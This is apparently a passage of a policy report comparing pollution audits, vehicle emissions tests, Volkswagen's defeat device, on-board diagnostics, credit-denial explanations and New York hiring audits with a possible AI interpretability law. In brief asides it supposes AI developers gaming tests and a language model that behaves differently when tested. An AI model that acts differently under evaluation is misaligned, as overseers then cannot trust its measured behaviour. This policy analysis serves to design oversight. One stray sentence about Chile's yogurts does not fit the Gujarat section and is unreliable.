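Companies usually choose and pay the outside auditors who are meant to correct bad self-reporting. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how much this matters in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

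From 1996, Gujarat's most polluting factories had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their air and water pollution and sent the results to the state regulator. Everyone involved agreed that the results were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

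The experiment covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, and put a random half of them under new rules:

| | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The factory paid a negotiated price | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Rechecks | None that auditors knew of | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of readings, unannounced |
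| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the rechecks |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories audited under the usual system. The legal limit for soot and dust from boilers was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors had reported 73 percent of these factories at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, but the colleges found only 19 percent in that range. The auditors reported that 7 percent of the factories broke the limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent did.

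Chile's yogurts had really lost sugar, but the auditors produced this bunching by making numbers up, and they seem to have picked ones that wouldn't attract attention. They even reported some very clean factories as only just legal, perhaps because inventing an ordinary number cost less than documenting an exceptionally good one. Only the rechecks ruled out the possibility that factories were carefully keeping their pollution just within the law.

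Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. But some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules still put 39 percent of soot and dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the rechecks.

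The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For one common measure of organic waste in water, it was 203 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit was 30.) Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, which makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the usual system. Limiting the influence of the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

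Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some rechecks. If a central fund paid auditors more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the money and still take bribes. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect.

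Honest auditors still need a regulator willing to act. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of the factories, so factories had reason to fear a bad report. Under the new rules, auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its pollution controls properly just for that day.

An AI regulator could copy most of this design. It could assign evaluators to developers at random, pay them from a levy on the industry, and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Rechecking might be easier than in Gujarat, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for the second team, whereas pollution could have changed in the 10 days that typically passed between the auditor's visit and the colleges'. But the colleges and the auditors measured the same pollutants with the same equipment and procedures.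 Evaluators have no common method yet for measuring faithfulness, so if they were paid a bonus for matching the recheck, they might only learn to guess what the second team would find.

### Greenhouse-gas reports

Since 2010 the EPA has also run a Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which generally covers sites that emit the equivalent of at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The program requires them to report their emissions but not to reduce them. Sorabh Tomar's *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (2023) found that industrial sites cut their emissions by 7.9 percent after the disclosures began. Tomar attributes this partly to companies comparing themselves with their peers, as the managers who spoke to Cohen did with toxic releases.

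Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Jinghong Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, found a similar benefit at power plants. Plants in the programme reduced their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by about 7 percent. But companies that also owned plants outside the programme shifted some of their emissions to those plants, where the public would not see them. Each plant's report could therefore be accurate and still overstate how much the company had improved. An AI developer could similarly move its hardest work from a model with a required interface to an internal model without one.

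Britain has required listed companies to publish their greenhouse-gas emissions in their annual reports since 2013. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar et al., 2021) found that the affected companies cut emissions by about 8 percent relative to similar European ones, with no significant change in their gross margins. Its emissions figures came from the European carbon market, where outside verifiers must approve them, so the fall is unlikely to be only a change in reporting, although companies hire those verifiers. Most of these figures were already public for individual sites, but putting a company-wide total in a document that investors read still seems to have made a difference.

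The American programme may not last. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end reporting for most industries and suspend it for much of the oil and gas industry until 2034, saying this would save businesses up to $2.4 billion. Companies would then lose the figures that let them compare themselves with competitors.

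## Vehicle emissions tests and on-board diagnostics

Factories can estimate their toxic releases, but car makers must put a new model through a laboratory test before selling it. Measuring exhaust gas should be more reliable than estimating it, but car makers know exactly what the test will involve. On-board diagnostics are the closest physical precedent for a required interpretability interface. The law requires cars to have these systems, which monitor the emission controls and report faults through a standard port.

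### A test everyone knows in advance

Until 2017, European laboratories tested new car models on the New European Driving Cycle. A professional driver ran the car on rollers, following a set series of speeds and accelerations. The laboratory captured the exhaust and calculated fuel consumption from the gases in it. A separate test measured the car's drag by letting it coast freely.

A fixed test routine makes car models comparable, but it also lets engineers learn which conditions count. The European cycle never went above 120 kilometres an hour and left the air conditioning off, so wasting fuel at 140 did not hurt a car's rating. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) describes how car makers also removed side mirrors and optional equipment from the test car, taped over its seams and overinflated its tyres. They could also tune the engine to the exact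 speeds in the cycle. Outside laboratories ran the tests, but the car makers paid them, as Gujarat's factories paid their auditors.

Much of this was legal, because the rules did not expressly forbid modified test cars. An AI developer that knew the questions in a readability test could likewise train its model on similar ones, and a regulator would struggle to say which rule the developer had broken.

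### The gap between laboratory and road

The usual measure of the problem is the percentage by which a car's carbon dioxide emissions on the road exceed the official figure. Fuel use gives nearly the same percentage, since burning a litre of petrol always produces about the same amount of carbon dioxide. A car officially rated at 5 litres per 100 kilometres that uses 6 on the road has a gap of 20 percent.

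The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has tracked this gap using the fuel logs that German drivers post on the website Spritmonitor. Its latest report, by Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, puts the gap at 4 percent for cars registered in 2001 and about 37 percent for those registered in 2016. Some gap would exist without any gaming, because people drive fast, carry luggage and use the air conditioning, but they did those things in 2001 too.

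Reynaert and Sallee have better evidence of gaming because they can date the change in policy. Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on a car's fuel rating. That year the EU announced a limit on the average emissions of each company's new cars, and several countries soon tied car taxes to the same rating. No car maker met the limit when the EU announced it, and a company that changed nothing would have faced an average fine of 1,250 euros per car.

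One study used records of 66 million visits to petrol stations by Dutch drivers with company fuel cards to measure the gap between official and actual fuel consumption. The gap was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007, but it averaged over 50 percent for 2014 models. The rise was similar for every car maker. It implies that about 65 percent of the improvement in official fuel economy after the policy began did not occur on the road.

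The Dutch drivers mostly had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, which may explain why their gap was larger than the German one, but not why the gap grew so quickly. A more serious objection is that some legitimate technologies save more fuel in the test than on the road. For example, a system that stops the engine at red lights saves a lot of fuel in a test cycle with a lot of idling. The fuel records don't show how much of the gap comes from such technologies and how much from tricks like taping up the test car, so the 65 percent figure measures how much progress was illusory, but only approximately measures deliberate gaming.

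The gap grew much less in the United States. In CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), Uwe Tietge of the ICCT attributes this to independent testing of cars already on American roads. That is plausible, but American rules were also much more explicit about how to prepare the test car, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered more.

### Who gained from the gaming

Reynaert and Sallee argue that car buyers were probably better off overall, even though they paid more for fuel than the label had led them to expect.

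Without an emissions limit, gaming does hurt buyers, who choose the wrong car and overpay for it because it looks more economical than it is. Under a limit, gaming can lower prices instead. To comply honestly, a company must add expensive technology or push customers towards cars they like less. Gaming is cheaper, and competition passes part of the saving on to buyers. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations of the European market, the benefit from lower prices was about ten times the harm from choosing the wrong car, over a wide range of assumptions.

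The calculation leaves out the climate, which was the reason for the limit. At $40 of damage per ton of carbon dioxide, the difference between the apparent and the real reductions cost $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014. That cost fell on people in general, most of whom had no dealings with the companies. Customers of an AI developer that gamed a readability rule might gain from lower prices in the same way.

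In the simulations, the emissions limit also roughly tripled what a single company could gain by gaming while its competitors stayed honest, which shows why honest companies find it hard to resist gaming.

### Volkswagen

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official test from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly turned, as happens when a car is on rollers. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

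The discovery was partly luck. The ICCT hoped to show European regulators that diesels could be clean, as they seemed to be under America's stricter limits, and paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of some. In 2013 the researchers put portable equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed tests in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-pollution regulator.

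Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update. CARB tested them again and found they still polluted too much. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its diesels for the next model year. About 11 million cars worldwide had the test-cheating software.

In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, mostly on buying back or repairing cars. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and paid another $4.3 billion in penalties. American courts sent two employees to prison, and in May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers of fraud. The company has put the total cost at more than 30 billion euros.

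The researchers needed no permission from Volkswagen, because anyone can rent a car and drive it. They could also compare road emissions directly with the laboratory result, since nitrogen oxides are the same gases on a road as on rollers. Once regulators knew what to look for, they could trace the cheating to software that someone had written. If a language model had learned in training to behave differently when tested, there would be no such code to find.

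### A car that reports its own faults

Volkswagen's cars had a monitoring system throughout, called on-board diagnostics (OBD). American law has required OBD in essentially its modern form on new cars since the 1996 model year. CARB describes it as a system in the engine's computer that monitors almost every emission-related component for malfunctions. It is needed because a worn or broken part can raise a car's emissions to many times the standard without the driver noticing.

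The on-board diagnostic system mostly infers faults from other signals rather than measuring pollution. For example, two sensors measure oxygen in the exhaust, one before the catalytic converter, which cleans the gases, and one after it. A healthy converter smooths out fluctuations in the oxygen level, so if the second reading fluctuates like the first, the converter has probably worn out. The computer then stores a fault code and, if the fault recurs, turns on a dashboard light. An inspector with a standard scanner can read the codes from any make of car. The scanner also shows which checks have run since someone last cleared the computer's memory.

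Car makers design these checks, and regulators decide how well they must work. The light usually has to come on before emissions exceed one and a half times the legal standard. Before selling a model, the company must document how each check works, what counts as a fault and the conditions in which the check runs. It must also install worn or broken parts in test cars and show that the system detects them. Because a check that almost never runs is useless, later rules required cars to record how often each one runs in ordinary driving.

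A regulator could ask for much the same from an AI developer. It could let the company design the interface, then plant a known fault in a copy of the model and check whether the interface shows it. But engineers know most of the ways a catalytic converter can fail, while nobody has comparable knowledge of how a neural network can fail.

Approval did not keep every company honest. In 1998 Honda agreed to a settlement worth $267 million after the US government alleged that it had disabled the check for engine misfires on 1.6 million cars. The government also sued Toyota over 2.2 million vehicles whose systems were too slow to detect leaking fuel vapour, and settled in 2003 for about $34 million. Volkswagen's diagnostics evidently did not expose its cheating, since its cars kept passing inspections for years. A system designed to detect broken parts will not necessarily report a working part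 that the company's own software has turned down.

### How well the diagnostics work

US law requires 33 state and local areas to test vehicle emissions, and most of them inspect cars through the diagnostic port, according to EPA's *Vehicle Emissions On-Board Diagnostics (OBD)*. Plugging in a scanner is quicker and cheaper than testing a car on rollers.

Early comparisons were less reassuring, because many cars that failed one kind of inspection passed the other. The OBD Policy Workgroup's *Findings and Recommendations* (2002), written by advisers to the EPA, addressed concerns from the National Academy of Sciences about how often ageing cars would fail and about failing cars that needed a repair but did not yet pollute heavily. The second concern arises partly because the system is meant to give a warning before a fault causes heavy pollution, so an exhaust test done at that point will make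 the warning look like a false alarm.

Even a mature standard has exceptions. The California Bureau of Automotive Repair's *On Board Diagnostic Test Reference* gives inspectors instructions for vehicles with known testing difficulties, including when to send one to a state-run referee station.

Most of the cheating inspectors see is by drivers and repair shops. The simplest trick is to clear the fault codes just before the inspection. Clearing them also resets the record of which checks the car has run, so inspectors turn away cars with too many unfinished checks. Cars made since about 2010 also store some codes that a scanner can't erase.

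Inspectors also cheat, for example by "clean plugging", which means connecting the machine to a healthy car and issuing the certificate to a different one. The California Bureau of Automotive Repair brought a case against stations over 12 vehicles whose inspections had produced anomalous data. The stations replied that the cars must have contained simulators, small devices that send false readings, and said they had known nothing about it. The decision was that the stations had committed fraud and should lose their licences. Simulators do exist, though, and American Recycler reported charges against people at another inspection shop who allegedly fitted them to cars that had failed, for up to $150 each. Investigators had sent two undercover cars to the shop.

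Some truck owners remove the emission controls and alter the software so that it no longer reports faults. A Texas study, NCTCOG's *Tamper Detect Study Overview* (2023), compared physical inspections with diagnostic data. Some trucks visibly had straight pipes where the filters should have been, but on at least one, the parts looked intact from outside and only the diagnostic data revealed the tampering. California now checks for altered diagnostic software as well. Under CARB's *Referee Referral* rules, the owner of a truck with a modified system must restore the manufacturer's version and take the truck to a referee.

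Cars now report an identification number and a kind of checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. An AI regulator would need similar protection against its own version of clean plugging, in which a developer supplies readouts from a better-behaved model than the one its customers use. The regulator could compare a checksum of the model it tested with one from the model in service, but it would need access to the developer's servers to trust the second checksum.

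### Europe's new test and its fuel meters

Europe responded to the gap and to the Volkswagen scandal by changing the tests. From 2017 new models had to pass a road test for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, measured with portable equipment like that used in West Virginia. The driver follows a route in real traffic, so engineers cannot tune the car to an exact sequence of speeds. At first the EU allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and it later lowered this to about 1.5 times.

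For carbon dioxide, Europe kept a laboratory test but replaced the old cycle with a longer, more realistic one, the WLTP. In 2015 the ICCT predicted that this would roughly halve the gap between test results and real-world emissions but might create new loopholes. Its later studies found that the gap was 8 percent in 2018 and 14 percent in 2022.

Part of that growth may come from an incentive for car makers to record high emissions when the new test was introduced. The EU had set future targets as percentage cuts from each company's starting level on that test, and in 2018 the European Commission found signs that car makers were inflating their results to get an easier target. A high official figure makes the gap look small at first. Any rule that required AI developers to improve on their own first score would give them a similar incentive to make that score worse.

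The EU also began measuring fuel use outside the laboratory. Since 2021 every new car with an engine has had to carry a meter that records its lifetime fuel use and distance. Car makers must prove the meter's accuracy when they seek approval. Garages read the meter during repairs, and since 2023 inspectors can read it too if the owner agrees. New models approved from 29 November 2026 must send the data wirelessly.

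Díaz and colleagues analysed readings from about 7.8 million cars:

| Gap between road and official emissions, by year of registration | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars | 18% | 18% | 19% |
| Plug-in hybrids | 265% | 323% | 401% |

Car makers supplied all the published readings, but there is no sign that they have been hiding fuel use, since the meters show a larger gap for ordinary cars than drivers' own logs do (11 to 12 percent in the same years). The difference is probably because the logs leave out most company cars. Car makers will have more reason to hide fuel use if the EU starts to base penalties on the meters, as the Commission is considering for 2030, and independent logs will then be more useful.

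The official average emissions of new cars in Europe fell by 28 percent between 2018 and 2023, but Díaz and colleagues estimate from the readings that real emissions fell by only 15 percent. Nearly all of the real reduction came from people buying electric cars. Excluding electric cars, the official average fell by 16 percent and the real one by an estimated 1 percent.

### The trouble with plug-in hybrids

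A plug-in hybrid can run on an engine or on a battery charged from the mains. The test combines the two into a single rating using a "utility factor", the share of driving that regulators assume is electric. *Good on Paper*, a pseudonymous blog (LeRaffl, 2026), gives an example. Suppose a car emits almost nothing on the battery and 160 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on petrol. If regulators assume that 75 percent of driving is electric, the rating is 0.25 × 160 = 40 grams per kilometre. If they assume 25 percent, the rating is 120.

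The assumption has been far too generous, mainly because owners do not plug in as often as it implies. The newest figures come from T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. T&E is a campaign group that opposes favourable treatment for these cars, but it used official meter data from 220,000 of them. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams per kilometre on the road, against an official 24. Conventional cars emitted 169, so the plug-ins emitted only 14 percent less. The plug-ins' official emissions were 15 percent lower than those of 2023 models, but their real emissions were 5 percent higher.

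Nobody had to cheat to produce those numbers, because the formula assumes more electric driving when a car has a longer electric range. A bigger battery therefore improves the rating even if the owner never charges it. But car makers have a strong interest in keeping the formula, because the official figure counts towards their fleet average, and they pay 95 euros per car for every gram that average is over their limit. If a tenth of a company's sales are plug-in hybrids, counting each at 145 grams instead of 24 would raise its average by about 12 grams. For a company already at its limit, that would cost about 1,150 euros for every car it sold, including those that aren't plug-in hybrids.

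The meters were meant to settle this. The EU tightened the assumption in 2025 and planned a second correction for new models from 29 November 2026. The car makers' association lobbied to cancel the second correction, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*. The day before the correction was due, the Commission proposed to freeze the assumption until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, as Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026) reported. The Commission said the freeze would give companies time to invest in better cars and encourage longer ranges. Longer ranges could help drivers who charge their cars, but the 2024 figures give little reason to expect range alone to change people's habits.

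The meters will keep recording the gap during the freeze, and anyone can compare the results with the official ratings. Similarly, under an interpretability law, there could be accurate evidence that a readout is misleading but no change to the legal score. EU governments and the European Parliament can still object to the freeze, and a committee of national representatives is due to vote on 8 December 2026.

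## Required explanations for credit and hiring decisions

Since the 1970s, American lenders that refuse someone credit have had to give the main reasons. Because many lenders use statistical models to decide, these notices are the oldest required explanations of decisions made with such models. A lender can comply by listing reasons that are correct but of little use to the applicant.

### From lost points to reasons

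Lenders' duty to explain credit decisions comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) links this duty to efforts to prevent discrimination, correct errors in credit reports and teach people to manage their money. Federal guidance discourages lenders from giving more than four reasons for a decision.

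Suppose a lender gives points for six factors and approves anyone who scores at least 190. An applicant scores 140. To find the reasons, the lender compares her points on each factor with a benchmark. The guidance allows several benchmarks, including the average for all applicants and the scores of those who only just passed. The numbers here are invented:

| Factor | Her points | Average applicant | Points lost | Applicants who just passed | Points lost |
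|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances relative to limits | 20 | 45 | 25 | 34 | 14 |
| Late payments | 30 | 50 | 20 | 46 | 16 |
| Age of oldest account | 15 | 30 | 15 | 22 | 7 |
| Recent applications for credit | 25 | 35 | 10 | 28 | 3 |
| Income | 30 | 36 | 6 | 38 | 8 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 22 | 2 | 24 | 4 |
| Total | 140 | 218 | 78 | 192 | 52 |

Compared with the average applicant, the woman denied credit lost the most points on card balances, late payments, the age of her oldest account and recent applications. Compared with people who just passed, she lost the most on the same factors, except that income replaces recent applications. Both lists are correct, so a lender that would rather not discuss income can use the first comparison.

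The lender then turns each factor into a reason code, a stock phrase for the notice. Some phrases on the sample list in the federal rules are fairly clear, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", but "Length of employment" leaves the applicant to guess what was wrong with it. Lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, according to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023).

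Suppose the applicant gets the first list and acts on it. She pays down her cards until she earns the average 45 points for them, which raises her total to 165. She then pays everything on time until she earns the average 50 points for that, which raises her total to 185. The lender refuses her again. The notice was accurate, but she had no way of knowing that fixing the two main problems would not be enough.

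Many lenders stick to the sample phrases or similarly broad ones because this reduces legal uncertainty and hides their methods from competitors. Companies copy each other's risk warnings for similar reasons. Still, most applicants would probably understand a stock phrase better than the name of an input in a credit model.

### When the lender can't read its own model

With a scorecard, anyone can check the subtraction. A machine-learning model may use hundreds of inputs in combination, and the lender needs a second program to estimate which ones mattered. For example, a model might learn that late mortgage payments are a much worse sign when the borrower owes $200,000 than when they owe $50,000. If the notice mentions only late payments, it leaves out the role of the amount owed. FinRegLab points out that if the notice mentions both, the borrower might rush to pay down the mortgage and fall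 behind on other loans.

In 2022 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in a circular on such models that lenders could not excuse themselves by claiming that their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". Lenders also had to validate any tool they used to approximate a complex model, but the bureau did not tell them how, or how accurate the tool had to be. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned that choosing the nearest phrase on the sample list was not enough if that phrase did not give the real reason.

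*Explainable AI in Finance*, a guide from the software vendor WitnessAI, says CFPB guidance has "come and gone" since then but treats the principle on opaque models as still in force. That is a reasonable view of the law, because Congress wrote the duty to give reasons into the statutes and a circular only interprets it. Lenders would still have that duty if the bureau withdrew both circulars, though how strictly the bureau enforces it could vary.

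### Testing the explanation tools

Blattner and Spiess, with the non-profit research organisation FinRegLab, tested how well such tools work on credit models. They used American credit-bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to train models ranging from a traditional regression with about forty inputs to a neural network with several hundred. They then selected 3,000 applicants who would have been refused because one of the models estimated their chance of default at above 10 percent. They used nine tools, five from companies and four open-source, to identify the four inputs that contributed most to each refusal.

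Six of the tools used SHAP, which estimates an input's contribution from how much the prediction changes without it. The other three used LIME, which builds a simple model that imitates the complex one for people similar to the applicant.

Nobody knows the true reasons behind a complex model's prediction, so Blattner and Spiess had to measure faithfulness indirectly. In one test, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused person on the four named inputs. If those inputs really explained the refusal, the model should usually refuse the match as well. In the other, they changed the four inputs in the applicant's favour, where possible, and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. They compared the results with those for four inputs picked at random. These are the averages for the complex models:

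| How the four inputs were chosen | Matching applicants the model accepted | Change in predicted risk of default | Refused applicants approved after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four best SHAP tools | 4% | down 4 points | 13% |
| Three LIME tools | 28% | up 1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | none | 2% |

The LIME tools did only slightly better than chance, and one scored as low as 42 percent, well below chance. Using SHAP did not guarantee a good result either. The four best tools ranked inputs by how much each had raised the applicant's risk. The other two ranked them by the size of their effect in either direction, so they could list something that had helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. With the worst SHAP tool, the model accepted 24 percent of the matching applicants. An applicant could not tell from the notice which setting the lender had used.

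The tools also gave different explanations for the same applicant and model. On the traditional regression, two SHAP tools typically had 2.4 of their four inputs in common. On the complex models they shared 1.3, and even the four best tools shared only 1.8. Much of the difference among good tools involved near-duplicates, such as payments 30 and 60 days late, and it largely disappeared when Blattner and Spiess grouped related inputs. Broad reason codes therefore have an advantage, since they make the explanation depend less on which tool the lender bought.

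Rudin's complaint that LIME and SHAP are untrustworthy fits the LIME results on complex models well, but is too harsh on the best SHAP tools. LIME did much better on the traditional regression, where changing the inputs it named lowered the predicted risk more than changing those named by the best SHAP group. But a lender would have less need for a tool there, because it could read the regression directly.

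Blattner and Spiess could not test the notices that applicants receive, because the credit bureau made them hide some of the inputs' names from the companies, so nobody could translate the inputs into reason codes. Their tests can show that a tool did better than chance and better than other tools, but not that it found the most important inputs. Even with the best tool, changing the four inputs it named, out of several hundred, would have won approval for only 15 percent of the refused applicants.

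A lender is free to try several tools and keep the one whose reasons cause the fewest complaints, without falsifying anything. A regulator with access to the model could guard against this by running both tests on the lender's chosen tool, since neither test requires knowing the true reasons in advance.

### The European right to an explanation

European data-protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes an important decision about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about how much this required. The EU's Court of Justice gave its clearest answer on 27 February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company.

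A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a 10-euro-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment. When she asked for an explanation, the information she received indicated that her credit was good. The court ruled that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand them. The court suggested that a company might instead tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

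For the applicant with 140 points, such an explanation might be that an average record of late payments would have raised her score to 160, still 30 short. That is far more useful than just citing "late payments", but it is harder to produce for a complex model, where changing a few inputs may barely move the prediction. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful, but the court did not set a test for faithfulness.

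Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company making this claim must show the material to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same procedure would address much of AI developers' objection that publishing chains of thought would help their rivals.

This right mainly concerns decisions made without real human involvement, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The court had already narrowed a similar loophole in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit bureau Schufa that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Otherwise the bureau could have said that it made no decision, and the lender could have said that it didn't know how the score was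 produced.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make using an AI system's output. Someone seriously harmed by such a decision can ask the bank or employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and recruitment. But unless a system profiles people, its supplier can conclude that it is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

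Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force a few days earlier, postponed the rules for these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those rules, but it applies only to systems that count as high-risk, so it will probably have little effect before then.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), a disclosure rule for hiring software, took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it every year for racial and sex bias, and must post a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. The audit describes results for whole groups and does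 not explain why the tool rejected a particular candidate.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish any ratio, however low, and still comply.

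For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents in late 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both.

The evidence can't show that nearly every employer was breaking the law. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software and only one would be covered, depending on how each described its hiring process. An employer that posts nothing may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, may never have heard of the law, or may be hiding a bad result. Employers also send some notices to candidates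 by email, where the students could not have seen them.

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that break the law. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, although it still used them elsewhere. Another had posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

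An employer with a bad audit can hide it by staying silent, because many other silent employers may have nothing to disclose. Silence therefore doesn't reveal bad quality as it does in Grossman and Milgrom's ideal market. The employer also has good reason to stay silent, since the city's fines reach at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. Auditors told interviewers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

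An AI law could easily leave the same gap if it required an interface only for models that play a "substantial" part in important decisions, because each company would judge for itself whether its model did. Wright and colleagues recommend basing coverage on what a tool does, such as ranking candidates, regardless of how the employer says it uses the ranking. A regulator could also require every employer that considers itself exempt to file a signed statement explaining why. Anyone could then see that an employer that filed nothing was in violation.

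### What the published audits contain

The audits that employers did post were often poor evidence of fairness. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. The law lets an auditor use invented test data if there is too little real data. One auditor generated the candidates' scores with a random-number function, which would make any tool look fair. Employers can also pool their data, so an audit on one company's website may include little or no data on that company's own candidates.

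Missing information was a bigger problem, because 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some candidates. Suppose 20 more candidates in the earlier example had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 45 of 120 women, or 37.5 percent, and the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.75. If it selected all 20, the ratio rises to 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges wherever an audit gave enough detail, and 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing candidates are unlikely to all come from one group. Under the milder assumption that these candidates had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure was 28 percent.

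The evidence is less clear on whether employers published only good results. In Wright and colleagues' sample, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, which looks suspicious. In a larger collection, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits. The gap between the two figures is smaller than it seems, since a single audit can contain dozens of ratios. But the larger collection shows that many employers did publish an unfavourable ratio.

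The results are also hard to track over time. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, and the city keeps no public collection. Of 25 reports from 2023, Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13, although the law requires a new audit every year for a tool still in use.

### One violation or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called this enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. Nobody has fully investigated these, but they concerned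 matters such as the independence and methods of the companies' auditors and the public posting of results.

The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had the relevant expertise. Complaints were unlikely to make up for this, because 75 percent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

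Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published an audit. Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had found the audits, and the department worked from their lists. The review therefore covered only employers that had made some effort to comply.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of published audits. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, expect stricter enforcement. That seems likely for employers that publish, but an employer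 that publishes nothing faces little risk unless a candidate complains. Most candidates have no way of knowing that a covered tool assessed them.

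## How frontier AI developers have answered transparency laws

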